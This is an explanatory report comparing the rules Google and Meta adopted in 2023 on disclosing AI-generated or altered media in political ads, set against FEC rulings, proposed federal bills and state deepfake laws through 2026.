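# Google's and Meta's 2023 rules on disclosing AI in political ads

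## Google's rule of September 2023 and what led to it

In September 2023 Google announced that political advertisers on its platforms would have to disclose realistic images, video and audio that they had generated or altered with digital tools, including AI. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced a similar rule two months later. Both companies were preparing for the 2024 elections, and no US federal rule at the time required a campaign to tell voters that an ad contained AI-made pictures or sound.

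Google calls such material synthetic content. It includes invented scenes with nobody famous in them as well as deepfakes, which are realistic media that show a real person saying or doing something they never said or did. A disclosure is the advertiser's statement, to the platform or to viewers, that an ad contains synthetic content. A label is the notice that viewers can see on the ad itself.

### Online political ads before the rules

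By 2023 the large platforms already kept track of who bought political ads. *Rules of the Road*, a study for the Center for Democracy & Technology (Kurek, Harper and colleagues, 2024), traces this system to the 2016 US election and the investigations of foreign influence that followed it. Before 2018 social media companies had released no information about their political ad business. From the 2018 election cycle onward, several opened ad libraries, which are public archives that show political ads and who placed them. They also began to check political advertisers' identities and to restrict how finely those advertisers could target voters. Forecasts for 2024 put US spending on online political ads at $3.4 billion, up 156% on 2020.

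Google requires advertisers to pass an identity check before they can run election ads, its category for ads about candidates, parties or ballot measures. It uses the name from that check in a "Paid for by" disclaimer on most ad formats. The ads then go into a public archive, now called the Ads Transparency Center.

All of this shows a viewer who paid for an ad, but not whether its footage is real. Public law did not fill that gap. When Google acted, the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces US campaign finance law, had just begun to consider a petition on deepfakes in campaign ads. Congress had discussed legislation but passed none, and several states had discussed or adopted their own laws, as Chapman (2023) reported for the Associated Press in *Google to require disclosure for political ads that use AI*.

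### Two campaign videos of 2023

On 25 April 2023 Joe Biden announced that he would run for re-election. About an hour later the Republican National Committee (RNC) released a 30-second video imagining his second term. Anchorage Daily News' *Republicans counter Biden’s reelection bid announcement with dystopian, AI-aided video* (2023) describes it in full. In the video, China invades Taiwan, crowds of migrants cross a river, and soldiers appear on the outskirts of San Francisco, which the authorities have supposedly closed because of crime and fentanyl. The voices sound like news reporters, and one says over images of shuttered storefronts that 500 regional banks have closed. The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, called the video the first national campaign ad made entirely of AI-generated images.

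The RNC labelled the ad with small white text in the upper left corner that read "Built entirely with AI imagery", and the YouTube description also called it AI-generated, according to PetaPixel's *Republicans Launch Entirely AI-Generated Ad Attacking President Biden* (2023). Matt O'Shaughnessy, a visiting fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told reporters that the ad framed its scenes as hypothetical, which counted in its favour, but that the disclosure could have been more prominent.

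Six weeks later, on 5 June, the rapid response team of Florida governor Ron DeSantis's presidential campaign, DeSantis War Room, posted a 44-second video on Twitter. It attacked Donald Trump for not firing Anthony Fauci, the face of the government's COVID-19 response. Partway through, six pictures of the two men together fill the screen. Three are real photographs from March 2020. The other three show Trump embracing Fauci and kissing him, and forensic experts consulted for AFP's *Ron DeSantis ad uses AI-generated photos of Trump, Fauci* (2023) judged them almost certainly AI-made. Trump's hair was blurrier than the ears beside it, and the sign behind the two men, in what was meant to be the White House briefing room, did not spell "The White House".

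The DeSantis video presented fake images of invented past events as genuine. It set them among real photographs, and Semafor reported that the caption over the pictures was "REAL LIFE TRUMP". AFP's detailed account of the video mentions no label. The RNC's ad, by contrast, showed an invented future and said so in small print.

Both videos became standard examples in coverage of Google's announcement, though the rule would have had limited effect on either. The DeSantis video ran on Twitter, which Google does not own, and it may not have been an ad. Michigan Public's *DeSantis campaign shares apparent AI-generated fake images of Trump and Fauci* (2023) quotes a person with knowledge of the DeSantis operation: "This was not an ad, it was a social media post." The RNC video was on YouTube, which Google owns, but a rule about ads applies only when somebody pays to show the video to viewers. YouTube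 was preparing a separate labelling requirement for ordinary uploads, described in Google's *How we’re approaching the 2024 U.S. elections* (2023).

### Who has to disclose

Google announced the rule in a short notice, *Updates to Political content policy (September 2023)* (2023), and set it to take effect in mid-November 2023. It was the first large technology company to adopt such a requirement. That November, Dave Vorhaus of Google told a Senate forum that the company adopted the rule because tools for producing synthetic content were spreading and it wanted to extend the transparency it already offered through disclaimers and its ad library (Vorhaus, *Written statement of Dave Vorhaus, Google*, 2023).

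The rule applies to verified election advertisers in regions where Google requires verification. In November 2024, Google's *Political content* policy page listed eleven of these regions: Argentina, Australia, Chile, the European Union, India, Israel, Mexico, New Zealand, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. The rule therefore covered several of the biggest votes of 2024, including India's. It now covers less territory because the EU is no longer on the list. Google's *Update to Political Content policy (September 2025)* (2025) restricts political advertising, as EU Regulation 2024/900 defines it, in the EU. Google bars most kinds of political ads in some other countries, such as Brazil, so there are no ads of those kinds to label.

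What counts as an election ad varies by country. In the United States it is any ad that features one of the following:

- a current holder of, or candidate for, a federal, state-level or territory-level elected office;
- a federal, state or territory-level political party;
- a state or territory-level ballot measure that has qualified for the ballot.

The word "features" means that the advertiser need not be a campaign. Google used to exempt news organisations and sellers of commercial products from its election ad policy, but Kurek and colleagues found that it had removed both exemptions by 2024. In April 2026 Google extended verification to merchants whose Shopping ads contain some kinds of political content, in the United States and eight other countries, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google To Update Shopping Ads Political Content Policy On April 16* (2026).

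The definition is narrow in other respects. The US list does not include city and county offices, so the disclosure rule does not cover a paid ad with a deepfake of a mayoral candidate unless the ad also features someone or something on the list. Ads about issues are also excluded. Axios' *Google to require disclosure for AI in election ads* (2023) gave climate change and abortion rights as examples of subjects the rule would not cover, but an ad about an abortion measure on a state ballot does count as an election ad. Meta's category is wider and includes debated social issues even when they are not on a ballot.

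### What they have to disclose

The rule covers images, video and audio but not text, so a campaign may have a chatbot write every word of its ad without disclosing it.

In those media, the rule applies to ads containing synthetic content that "inauthentically depicts real or realistic-looking people or events". This includes content altered digitally without AI, such as a speech that an editor splices by hand to change its meaning. An obvious cartoon of a candidate would seem to fall outside the rule because it is not realistic. The people shown need not exist, since "realistic-looking people" includes an AI-generated nurse or an invented crowd of angry voters. The rule applies whether or not the advertiser meant to mislead anyone.

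Google gives two examples of ads that need a disclosure, and stresses that the list is not complete. One is an ad that makes a person appear to say or do something they did not say or do. The other is an ad that alters footage of a real event, or generates a realistic portrayal of one, to show scenes that never took place. The videos of spring 2023 fit these examples almost exactly. One showed Trump kissing Fauci and the other showed San Francisco sealed off by an army, and neither had happened. If the RNC had paid to run its video on YouTube after November 2023, the video would have needed a disclosure. Its small white text might not have been enough, because the disclosure must be "clear and conspicuous" and placed where users are likely to notice it.

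There is one exemption. Advertisers need not disclose synthetic content that is "inconsequential to the claims made in the ad". Google's list of such edits runs:

- resizing an image;
- cropping;
- correcting colour or brightness;
- correcting defects, such as removing "red eye";
- editing a background, provided the edit does not create a realistic depiction of actual events.

Most of that list is routine photo editing, and without an exemption nearly every professional ad would carry a label. The last item, background edits, will cause disputes. Earlier in 2023, Never Back Down, a political committee supporting DeSantis, added fighter jets flying overhead to video of one of the governor's speeches, according to AFP. The jets have no bearing on any policy claim. But they alter footage of a real event to show something that did not happen, as in Google's own example, and an ad that presents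 DeSantis as an impressive figure arguably makes a claim that the jets support. The policy's wording does not settle whether such an edit is exempt. The safer reading is that the advertiser should disclose it, but the advertiser makes the first decision.

The policy also does not name an exemption for satire. In May 2023 Trump mocked the glitchy launch of the DeSantis campaign with a fake video in which apparently AI-generated voices imitated DeSantis, Elon Musk, Adolf Hitler and Satan, among others. No listener would mistake it for a real recording. The text leaves open whether such a joke "inauthentically depicts" real people in Google's sense.

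### The checkbox of July 2024

For about the first seven months of the rule, advertisers wrote their own labels and chose where to put them, subject to the "clear and conspicuous" standard. Google's *Update to our policy on Disclosure requirements for synthetic content (July 2024)* (2024) changed this.

Since then, advertisers have ticked a box under "Altered or synthetic content" in their Google Ads campaign settings if an election ad contains material that meets the test. Whether they must do anything more depends on where the ad appears. Google generates the label itself for ads in feeds and Shorts (YouTube's short vertical videos) on mobile phones, and for in-stream ads, which play before or during another video, on computers, phones and television screens.

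For every other format, the advertiser must tick the box and also add a prominent label to the ad itself. Google suggests wording such as "This audio was computer generated" or "This image does not depict real events", but lets the advertiser adapt it to the context.

The change made the system more uniform, at least in the video formats where a deepfake is likely to do the most damage. Google also now receives a declaration for each campaign with synthetic content, including those it does not label itself. The weak point is still that Google adds no automatic label unless the advertiser ticks the box.

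The requirement has hardly changed since. In July 2025 Google announced revised guidance on election ad disclosures and a new layout for the policy page. But the test, examples, exemption and checkbox procedure on Google's *Political content* page were the same in August 2026 as in November 2024, apart from small changes in wording.

### A label does not excuse a deceptive ad

Ahead of the 2020 presidential election, well before it had a disclosure rule, Google banned ads that manipulate media to deceive, defraud or mislead. The ban still stands, and Google's *Manipulated media* page gives as an example "Deceptively doctoring media related to politics, social issues, or matters of public concern". The ban is broader than the disclosure rule in that it covers ads about issues as well as election ads, so a faked clip in an ad about immigration can break it even though no disclosure rule applies.

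Google does not allow election ads that use manipulated media to deceive people, even if the advertiser ticks the disclosure box. If an ad is not deceptive but contains realistic synthetic content that bears on its claims, the advertiser may run it with a disclosure. Kurek and colleagues describe the disclosure rule as a way to let campaigns use AI without deceiving anyone.

In practice the two policies overlap, because a candidate appearing to say words they never said is both Google's leading example of content that needs a disclosure and the most familiar form of political deception. A prominent label could keep viewers from being fooled, but neither policy page explains how much weight Google's reviewers give a label when they decide whether an ad deceives. The collage in the DeSantis video had "REAL LIFE TRUMP" across the top and included genuine photographs. A small-print disclosure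 of synthetic content would have contradicted that caption, and a reviewer would still have had good grounds to reject the ad.

### Penalties and detection

When Google announced the rule, its spokesperson Michael Aciman told Axios that the company would use human reviewers and technical tools to examine ads, and would reject or remove those that broke the rule. Google would notify the advertiser, who could appeal or upload the ad again with a proper disclosure. It might suspend accounts for "pervasive or egregious" violations.

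Under its written policy, Google will not suspend an account for breaking the disclosure rule without at least seven days' warning. The same warning period applies to the ban on manipulated media. These terms were already in place at the time of the 2024 election. An advertiser that first breaks the disclosure rule in the last week of a campaign therefore cannot lose its account over it before polling day. Google can still take down the ad, which is the sanction that matters at that stage, but only if somebody notices the problem. The policy provides for no fines, but Google warns that it may give regulators information about an offending account and its political ads, or make that information public.

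Google has also tried to keep its own generative tools out of political advertising. When it launched AI features that create and customise images for advertisers in November 2023, it planned to block a list of "political keywords" from use as prompts, according to the Reuters report *Meta to bar political advertisers from using generative AI ads tools*. Kurek and colleagues describe the tools as off limits for election ads. Google was less categorical on a help page that was online in March 2026, where it wrote of "limiting" the use of its AI for political campaigns and said the system does not automatically suggest generated images for political ads.

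As a result, most synthetic content in election ads probably comes from other companies' software, which makes it harder for Google to identify. Google's watermarking system, SynthID, hides a signal in the pixels of images that Google's own models produce, so it can't identify a picture from Midjourney, the generator that one expert thought the RNC had probably used.

To detect AI content, Google therefore relies heavily on what advertisers tell it. In *Inside Google's new Ad Safety Report* (Buaya, 2025), Alex Rodriguez, Google's general manager of ads safety, said the company asks advertisers to be honest and to disclose, and follows up when it finds that they have not. He added that Google has tools that can recognise AI-generated content, but did not say how often they run on election ads or how many undisclosed fakes they have caught. The figures Google published for 2024 concern identity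 checks. Over 8,900 election advertisers passed the check for the first time, and Google took down 10.7 million election ads whose buyers had not passed it. Neither figure would include an unlabelled deepfake from a verified campaign.

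## Meta's rule of November 2023 and how it differed

Meta announced its rule on 8 November 2023, two months after Google's and on the same day as a House hearing on deepfakes (Klepper, 2023, *Meta updates AI deepfake policy for political ads*). In October, Senator Amy Klobuchar and Representative Yvette Clarke had written to Meta to ask why it did not already require political ads to disclose their use of AI, according to GZERO Media's *New rules for political ads*. Both were sponsoring a bill that would have made such disclosure compulsory.

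Klepper gave the rule's starting date as 1 January 2024, but Meta later set it as 11 January in an update to its announcement, *Helping People Understand When AI Or Digital Methods Are Used* (2023). Advertisers could add disclosures to active ads from 9 January, which suggests the rule also covered ads already running. The rule applied to Facebook and Instagram worldwide.

### The ads it covers

The rule applies to what Meta calls ads about social issues, elections or politics. The category takes in:

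- ads by, for or about a candidate, political figure, party or political action committee, and ads that argue for a particular election result;
- ads about any election, referendum or ballot initiative, including drives to get people to vote;
- ads about a social issue in the place where they run;
- ads that the law regulates as political advertising.

Google's list of US offices does not include any below state level. Meta's category includes local candidates, as Kurek and colleagues note, so a paid deepfake of a mayoral candidate needs a disclosure on Facebook but not on YouTube. Washington State is an exception, because Meta refuses ads about state and local elections there.

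The larger difference is that Meta's rule also covered ads about social issues. Meta defines these as sensitive topics that people debate heavily, that may sway an election, or that relate to existing or proposed legislation. Its US list includes crime, the economy, health, immigration, civil rights and environmental politics. An ad counts only if it advocates, debates or discusses such an issue. Kurek and colleagues add that Meta applies its transparency requirements to social issue ads only in certain countries, so the rule covered these ads in fewer countries than Meta's announcement implied.

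Suppose a pressure group pays to show an AI-generated clip of a crowd tearing down a border fence, while a narrator calls for tougher immigration law. The ad features no politician, party or ballot measure, so on YouTube it is not an election ad and the group does not have to disclose the use of AI, although Google could still remove the clip under its ban on deceptive media. On Facebook, the group must disclose the use of AI because immigration is one of Meta's listed issues and the clip shows a realistic event that never happened. If the group adds a photograph of a sitting senator, the ad falls under both companies' rules.

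Meta exempts ads whose main purpose is to sell something, even if they touch on a social issue. A company that advertises burglar alarms with an AI-generated break-in and a line about rising crime would probably not have to disclose anything. Meta also exempts news publishers on its list from the authorisation process for political advertisers. Kurek and colleagues describe this as a general exemption from the transparency requirements, but the policy mentions it only in connection with authorisation, so it is unclear whether a listed publisher must still disclose a synthetic image. Google no longer exempts either group.

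### What triggers a disclosure

Meta's rule, like Google's, leaves out text. It covers photorealistic images and video and realistic-sounding audio. Under the 2023 wording, it applied whether the advertiser used AI or any other digital method. An advertiser had to disclose such material in three situations:

1. A real person appears to say or do something that they did not.
2. The ad shows a realistic-looking person who does not exist or a realistic-looking event that never happened, or it alters footage of a real event.
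3. The ad realistically depicts an event that allegedly took place, but the image, video or audio is not a true recording of it.

The DeSantis campaign's pictures of Trump hugging Fauci would fall under the first of these, and the Republican National Committee's depiction of a sealed-off San Francisco would fall under the second.

The third deals with reconstructions. Suppose a witness accuses a governor of taking cash in a car park, and an opponent's ad recreates the scene with AI. The ad needs a disclosure even if the witness is telling the truth, because the footage is not a real recording of the event. Google's examples concern scenes that never took place, so an advertiser on YouTube has more room to argue that a faithful reconstruction needs no disclosure.

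Both companies exempt edits that do not matter to what the ad claims. Meta's examples are resizing, cropping, correcting colour and sharpening, but even these need a disclosure if they are "consequential or material" to the ad's claim. Cropping empty seats out of a rally photograph would arguably be material in an ad that boasts of the campaign's huge crowds. Meta's examples do not include background changes, which Google lists as exempt. The fighter jets that Never Back Down added to a DeSantis speech would therefore be harder to excuse on Facebook than on YouTube.

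### What happens to an ad

The pressure group has to confirm its identity and location to Meta and add a "Paid for by" disclaimer before it can run the border-fence ad. It then marks the campaign as being about issues, elections or politics, and declares whether the ad contains digitally created or altered media.

Meta's *Special Ad Categories*, a guide for developers whose software places ads automatically, describes a flag that each ad carries. Since 9 January 2024, the flag has had one setting for ordinary political ads and another for political ads with digitally created media. Google's checkbox, by contrast, covers a whole campaign. On Meta, a buyer who does not declare that an ad is political cannot declare that its footage is synthetic.

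Meta then reviews the ad, which can take up to 72 hours according to its *Guide to running social issue, electoral or political ads*. If the group has made the declaration, Meta adds the label itself. In 2024 the label read "Digitally created". Users would see it when they clicked on the ad, according to Klepper and Marketing Brew, a trade newsletter. Someone who saw the ad while scrolling through Facebook but didn't click on it could therefore miss the label and not learn that the fence never came down.

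Meta also records the disclosure in its Ad Library, which keeps political ads for seven years. The library already held more than 15 million US entries when Meta published *How Meta Is Planning for Elections in 2024* (Clegg, 2023). This record is more useful to journalists and researchers than to a voter who saw the ad once.

If the group does not disclose the clip and Meta finds out, Meta rejects the ad. Repeated failures "may result in penalties".

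As with Google, disclosure did not guarantee that an ad could run. At the time, Meta also rejected ads that its fact-checking partners had rated false, partly false, altered or missing context. They could rate an AI-generated clip "altered" if it was likely to mislead people. In the United States, Meta has since replaced the fact-checking programme with Community Notes, which users write and rate.

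Unlike Google, Meta blocks new political and social issue ads in the final week before a US election, because opponents may not have time to contest new claims. Ads that have already run may continue. For the 2026 midterms, an ad needed only one recorded view before the deadline (Meta, 2026). A campaign that wanted to use an undisclosed deepfake in the last week would have to get it through review earlier, which gives Meta and others a little longer to spot it.

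### What Meta left unexplained

When Meta announced the rule, Marketing Brew asked how it would determine whether an ad contained AI-generated content and what the penalties would be, but the company did not respond. Ten months later Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, repeated to the Senate Intelligence Committee that the company would reject ads that lacked the required disclosure and might penalise repeat offenders. He gave no details of either process (*Testimony of Nick Clegg*, 2024).

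According to Meta's general rules for advertisers, *Introduction to the Advertising Standards*, the company reviews ads mainly with automated systems and sometimes by hand, and may restrict the accounts of advertisers that break its rules. A restricted account is therefore one likely penalty for failing to disclose AI. But the political ads policy does not define how many failures count as "repeated" or how long a penalty lasts. Google, by contrast, promises seven days' warning before a suspension.

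Meta's silence on detection matters more, because a campaign deciding whether to disclose a deepfake had no way to judge its chances of getting caught. A rule that relies on advertisers to report themselves works best on those with the least to hide. Dan Lowden of Blackbird.AI, a technology firm that advises marketers, told Marketing Brew that the policy put "a lot of the onus" on advertisers.

In February 2024, Meta announced that it would look for industry-standard signals to identify AI images in ordinary posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. It began detecting some of these images automatically that year, but did not extend this kind of detection to ads made with other companies' tools until June 2026.

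### The ban on Meta's own AI tools

The week it announced the disclosure rule, Meta also barred political advertisers from using its own generative AI tools, which it had begun to offer in its ad-buying software a month earlier. The tools can produce images and headlines. The ban also covered ads in other sensitive areas, such as health, housing and finance. A spokesperson quoted in Tech.co's *Meta Will Require Political Ads to Disclose AI-Generated Content* said the ban would give the company time to understand the risks and build safeguards.

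Meta's ban on political advertisers using its AI software was separate from its disclosure rule, though news reports often conflated the two. A campaign could not use Meta's software to generate a picture of its opponent in handcuffs, but it could make the picture in Midjourney and upload it to Facebook with a disclosure. The ban kept Meta from producing political fakes itself but did little to reduce the number advertisers could bring in from elsewhere.

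Kurek and colleagues found the ban still in force in September 2024. Its status since then is less certain, because Meta neither repeated nor lifted it in its February and June 2026 announcements about AI in political ads. The disclosure policy now refers to "third-party" AI tools, which would make sense if political advertisers still couldn't use Meta's own.

### The two rules side by side

At the time of the November 2024 election, the rules compared as follows.

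| | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Ads covered | Election ads; in the US, those featuring federal or state candidates, officeholders, parties or ballot measures | Political ads at all levels of government, plus ads on social issues |
| Media | Images, video and audio | Photorealistic images and video, realistic-sounding audio |
| Trigger | Synthetic content that inauthentically depicts real or realistic-looking people or events | A real person's invented words or acts; an invented person or event; altered footage of a real event; a recreation of an alleged event |
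| Who writes the label | Google in the main video formats, the advertiser in others | Meta |
| Where viewers see it | On the ad | After clicking on the ad |
| Sanction | Rejection or removal; possible suspension after at least seven days' warning | Rejection; unspecified penalties for repeated failures |

The triggers are similar, so most deepfakes of a presidential candidate would need a disclosure under either rule. The main differences are that Meta required disclosures from many more advertisers but put the label where fewer of an ad's viewers would see it. Google's approach is better for a voter deciding whether to believe a clip in an election ad. For an issue ad like the one with the border fence, Meta's label is more than Google requires, even though viewers have to click to see it.

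The wording of the labels differs too. Meta's "Digitally created" does not identify which part of an ad is fake, while Google lets advertisers in some formats write something more specific. Meta's label was still somewhat informative, because advertisers had to disclose only in the three situations on its list. Kurek and colleagues contrast it with "AI info", the label Meta put on ordinary posts in 2024, which could appear after even a minor AI edit.

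### The revision of 2026

Meta has since changed what advertisers must disclose. According to the policy's change log, Meta replaced "digitally created or altered" with a reference to content made or edited with "third-party generative AI tools". The log's entries are undated, but this change comes after the entry for October 2025, when Meta stopped running political ads in the EU. It was apparently made no later than 1 June 2026, when Meta announced a matching change to its labels. Meta may not have updated everything at once, since its guide for developers, last revised on 21 May 2026, still had the old phrase.

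The revision no longer requires advertisers to disclose manipulation done without generative AI. Under the 2023 wording, an advertiser who slowed down a senator's speech until the senator sounded drunk had to disclose the edit. The new wording doesn't cover that edit or a quotation spliced together by hand, though Google's rule still covers both. Meta's rule therefore applies to a wider range of ads than Google's but now to a narrower range of fakes, even though crude edits made without AI can be just as misleading.

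The revision adds a check that does not depend on the advertiser's honesty. Meta had been labelling some ads automatically since 2024, but only those made with its own tools, as Pavón (2025) described in *Expanding GenAI Transparency for Meta's Ads Products*. If political advertisers could not use those tools, the labels would never have appeared on their ads. On 1 June 2026 Meta began to extend automatic labels to ads made or edited with other companies' AI tools. Political advertisers must still make their own disclosures.

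To find these ads, Meta looks for provenance metadata, which is data attached to a media file that records how it was made. The main standard for this is C2PA. Social Media Today quotes Meta as saying that it labels an ad when it detects such metadata from tools such as Photoshop and DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator. The method works if the tool writes the metadata and nobody removes it. An advertiser can remove it by, for example, uploading a screenshot of the image. So the system should catch advertisers who forget to disclose, but will often miss those who intend to deceive.

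Labeling based on metadata can also label too much. When Meta began labeling ordinary posts this way, the labels did not always match what people thought of as AI-made, according to Kurek and colleagues, and the company softened the wording from "Made with AI" to "AI info".

Meta now also gives the "AI info" label to ads when it detects AI. To find it, a viewer has to open the three-dot menu in the corner of the ad and go to a screen called "About this ad". Meta chose this place because, according to Pavón, people wanted one central location for information about an ad. Meta says on a help page that the label will sometimes also appear next to "Sponsored" at the top of the ad, but does not explain when. In 2025 it had promised that more prominent position for every ad in which its own tools had generated a photorealistic human.

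Viewers can now check a suspicious clip in two taps if its metadata has survived or the advertiser has been honest, but they have little reason to open the menu unless they already suspect the clip is fake. The menu shows only that somebody used an AI tool, which could have been to invent a riot or to tidy up a background.

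## The FEC and the states: how public rules compared

Google and Meta could require disclosure by changing company policy. The FEC needs four commissioners' votes and a statute that covers the subject, and the one it had was about impersonation.

### Public Citizen's petitions

Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, petitioned the FEC in May 2023 to clarify that the federal ban on "fraudulent misrepresentation" covers deliberately deceptive AI content in campaign ads. On 22 June the six commissioners split 3–3 on whether to ask for public comments, so the petition did not proceed. Gersony (2023), in *FEC says it doesn't have authority to regulate AI content*, quotes the Republican commissioner Allen Dickerson as saying that the FEC's jurisdiction covered only campaigns that pretend to act for somebody else. Dickerson added that the commission had asked Congress to widen that jurisdiction.

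Public Citizen filed a second petition on 13 July, and fifty members of Congress wrote to support hearing it. Roll Call's *Effort to regulate ‘deepfake’ political ads moves forward* (2023) reported that this time the commissioners voted 6–0 to seek comments. The request went out on 16 August, three weeks before Google announced its rule, and drew more than 2,000 replies.

According to the FEC's *Artificial Intelligence in Campaign Ads* (2024), Public Citizen's petition would have treated deliberately false AI content about an opponent as fraud unless the ad carried a "clear and conspicuous disclosure" that AI had generated it and that it did not show real events. Google's standard also used the words "clear and conspicuous". In effect, the petition sought a federal labelling rule rather than a ban on deepfakes, though it would have bound only candidates and their agents.

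### A law against impersonation

The FEC voted on 19 September 2024, less than seven weeks before the election. It refused, 3–1 with two abstentions, to start work on a new regulation and then approved an interpretive rule 5–1, according to *FEC Issues No New Rulemaking in the use of AI*, a notice from AAPC, the political consultants' trade association.

The FEC's *Fraudulent Misrepresentation of Campaign Authority* (2024) is an interpretive rule, which is guidance on how an agency reads existing law. It takes up one page of the Federal Register and is not binding on anyone, including the FEC. It describes the statute as "technology neutral", so a fraud that the law already bars is still barred if somebody commits it with AI.

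The statute bars federal candidates and their agents from fraudulently posing as another candidate or party on a matter that damages the one they impersonate. It also bars anyone from posing as a candidate or party to raise money.

Suppose a candidate named Smith makes a fake recording in which an opponent, Jones, promises to abolish Social Security. Smith has probably broken the law if his campaign sends it out as a message from the Jones campaign, but probably not if he runs it as an attack ad marked "Paid for by Smith for Congress". The fraud has to concern who is speaking to the voter, and the attack ad correctly names Smith's campaign, even though Jones never said the words.

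The FEC's past cases follow this distinction. *Concurring Statement of Chairman Sean J. Cooksey* (2024) reviews several. In 2000 the campaign of Matta Tuchman, a California Republican, mailed a letter attacking the Democratic candidate on the letterhead of the Orange County Democrats, with the campaign's own name in tiny print on the back flap of the envelope. The commission found reason to believe that this broke the law. It found no violation in a satirical mailer that attributed invented statements to a candidate, because a disclaimer identified the real sender.

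A "Paid for by" disclaimer therefore helps protect an advertiser whose footage is fake. The statute also doesn't require an AI label, because it forbids a kind of fraud and does not regulate how ads are made. It restricts outside groups such as super PACs even less, since the first part does not apply to them and the second applies only when they ask for money.

### The commissioners' arguments

Cooksey, a Republican, argued that a deepfake of an opponent is closer to defamation, which is a matter for state courts. Cooksey also saw the bills then before Congress to give the FEC power over deceptive AI ads as evidence that it lacked that power. This reading of the statute is hard to fault. Public Citizen itself accepted that any rule would have "limited reach" and would not cover outside groups, but thought a limited rule was better than none.

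The constitutional argument is weaker. Cooksey wrote that a ban on deceptive AI ads would face strict scrutiny, the most demanding First Amendment test, and would probably fail because less restrictive options exist. But the petition let a campaign avoid a violation by disclosing, and disclosure is the less restrictive option mentioned in Cooksey's footnote. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Federal Election Campaigns* explains that the Supreme Court has applied a milder test, called exacting scrutiny, to campaign disclaimers. That test requires a substantial relation between the disclaimer requirement and a sufficiently important government interest.

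Cooksey also thought the FEC lacked the expertise to write such a rule and the evidence to support one, since it had not yet had an enforcement case involving AI. According to the statement, technology companies were already taking voluntary steps such as watermarking and AI detection. This gave the companies too much credit on political ads, where Google and Meta relied heavily on advertisers to report their own use of AI.

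In its comment, the Institute for Free Speech, which opposes limits on political speech, doubted that the FEC could show that a fake picture of Trump hugging Fauci was meant to do damage, because viewers need a lot of context to see the hug as an insult. The Regulatory Review's *Artificial Intelligence in Political Campaigns* (2024) summarises this and other comments.

Ellen Weintraub, the Democratic vice chair, cast the only vote against the interpretive rule. She accepted that the statute was limited but argued that the FEC could still have told campaigns how it would identify a fraudulent deepfake and what difference a disclaimer would make. It could have done so before the election if it had moved faster. The other two Democrats voted for the rule. In *Statement of Commissioners Dara Lindenbaum and Shana M. Broussard*, Lindenbaum and Broussard (2024) called it "a small piece of the puzzle"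 and looked to Congress for the rest. They also doubted that a rogue actor would obey a disclaimer rule as an ordinary campaign would.

### Broadcast ads and the bills in Congress

In 2024, Jessica Rosenworcel, chairwoman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting, proposed that radio and television stations ask political advertisers whether an ad contained AI-generated content. If it did, the station would air a disclosure immediately before or during the ad and record it in the station's public file, according to a summary by the law firm Pillsbury. The proposal covered both candidate and issue ads, and it applied to cable and satellite services but not to YouTube or Facebook.

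The FCC voted 3–2 along party lines in July to seek comments on its proposal. Cooksey had already warned Rosenworcel in a letter that parts of the plan fell within the FEC's exclusive jurisdiction and would "sow chaos among political campaigns", according to ABC News' *FCC pursues new rules for AI in political ads*. Weintraub (2024) wrote a letter welcoming the proposal. Brendan Carr, the FCC's senior Republican, voted against it and became chairman in January 2025. Federal law still did not regulate political ads that use AI in 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026).

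Congress considered several bills on AI in elections. The REAL Political Advertisements Act would have required the FEC to define AI-generated content and design a disclaimer for it. The Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act would have gone further by prohibiting materially deceptive AI media about candidates, which state laws usually target. A Senate committee approved a group of bipartisan bills on AI and elections in 2024, but none of these proposals became law. In October 2026 Representative Shontel Brown proposed that altered video or audio of candidates carry either the words "AI Disclaimer" or an "AI" symbol modelled on the copyright sign.

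### An agency without a quorum

In 2024 the FEC promised to apply the impersonation statute to AI case by case. From 1 May 2025 it could not decide any cases, because resignations and Trump's dismissal of Weintraub had left it without the four members it needs to enforce the law, issue rules or give advisory opinions. Its backlog passed 300 enforcement matters, about a third of them nearing the five-year limit for civil penalties, according to *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote* (Greenwood, 2026).

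The Senate was expected to confirm two Republican nominees, Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson, on 7 December 2026, which would restore the FEC's quorum a month after the midterms. The Justice Department could still bring criminal cases in the meantime (Garrett, 2025), but throughout the 2026 campaign no federal agency could tell a candidate whether a particular deepfake was legal.

### What the states require

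Before the 2024 election, 20 states had adopted laws requiring disclaimers on political ads with generative AI, according to AAPC's *Assessing AI Labels on Political Ads in the 2024 Election*. By late October 2026, four states banned certain deepfakes in political ads, 27 more required some disclosure and 19 had no rules, according to Higginbotham's *No disclosure rules for AI ads in Kansas, Missouri* (2026).

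Most of these laws are narrower than the companies' rules because they apply only to materially deceptive media, and often only in the last 30 to 120 days before an election. But they can also cover unpaid posts, which no ad policy does. The laws of New York, Florida and Minnesota, described here as they stood after changes in 2024, show how much the states differ.

| | New York | Florida | Minnesota |
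|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Realistic media showing something that did not happen, or significantly altering what did | Generative AI that appears to show a real person doing something they did not do, made to injure a candidate or deceive voters about a ballot issue | A realistic deepfake made without the person's consent and meant to injure a candidate or influence an election |
| Requirement | A label stating that the image, video or audio "has been manipulated" | A label stating that the ad was created wholly or partly with generative AI | No distribution, with or without a label |
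| Time window | None | None | 90 days before a party nominating convention, or once absentee voting has begun |
| Who is liable | Anyone who distributes or publishes it knowing that it is deceptive | Whoever paid for, sponsored or approved the ad | Anyone who distributes it, or contracts to, knowing it is a deepfake or recklessly ignoring the possibility |
| Consequence | The candidate shown can seek a court order and legal costs | Civil penalties; up to a year in jail and a $1,000 fine | Up to 90 days in jail and a $1,000 fine, more for repeat offences |
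| Duty on platforms to label | None | None | None |

Whether an ad needs a label under Florida's law depends on the advertiser's purpose, which is not a factor in Google's or Meta's rules. The Florida law also applies only to depictions of real people, so an ad showing an invented crowd of angry voters needs no label under it, though both platforms require a disclosure. New York's law, like Google's rule, also covers fakes made without AI. The New York law exempts parody and satire.

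Minnesota's ban applies even to labelled deepfakes, including ones that a campaign could run lawfully in Florida with a one-line label. Texas also bans deepfakes in the 30 days before an election.

### The challenges in court

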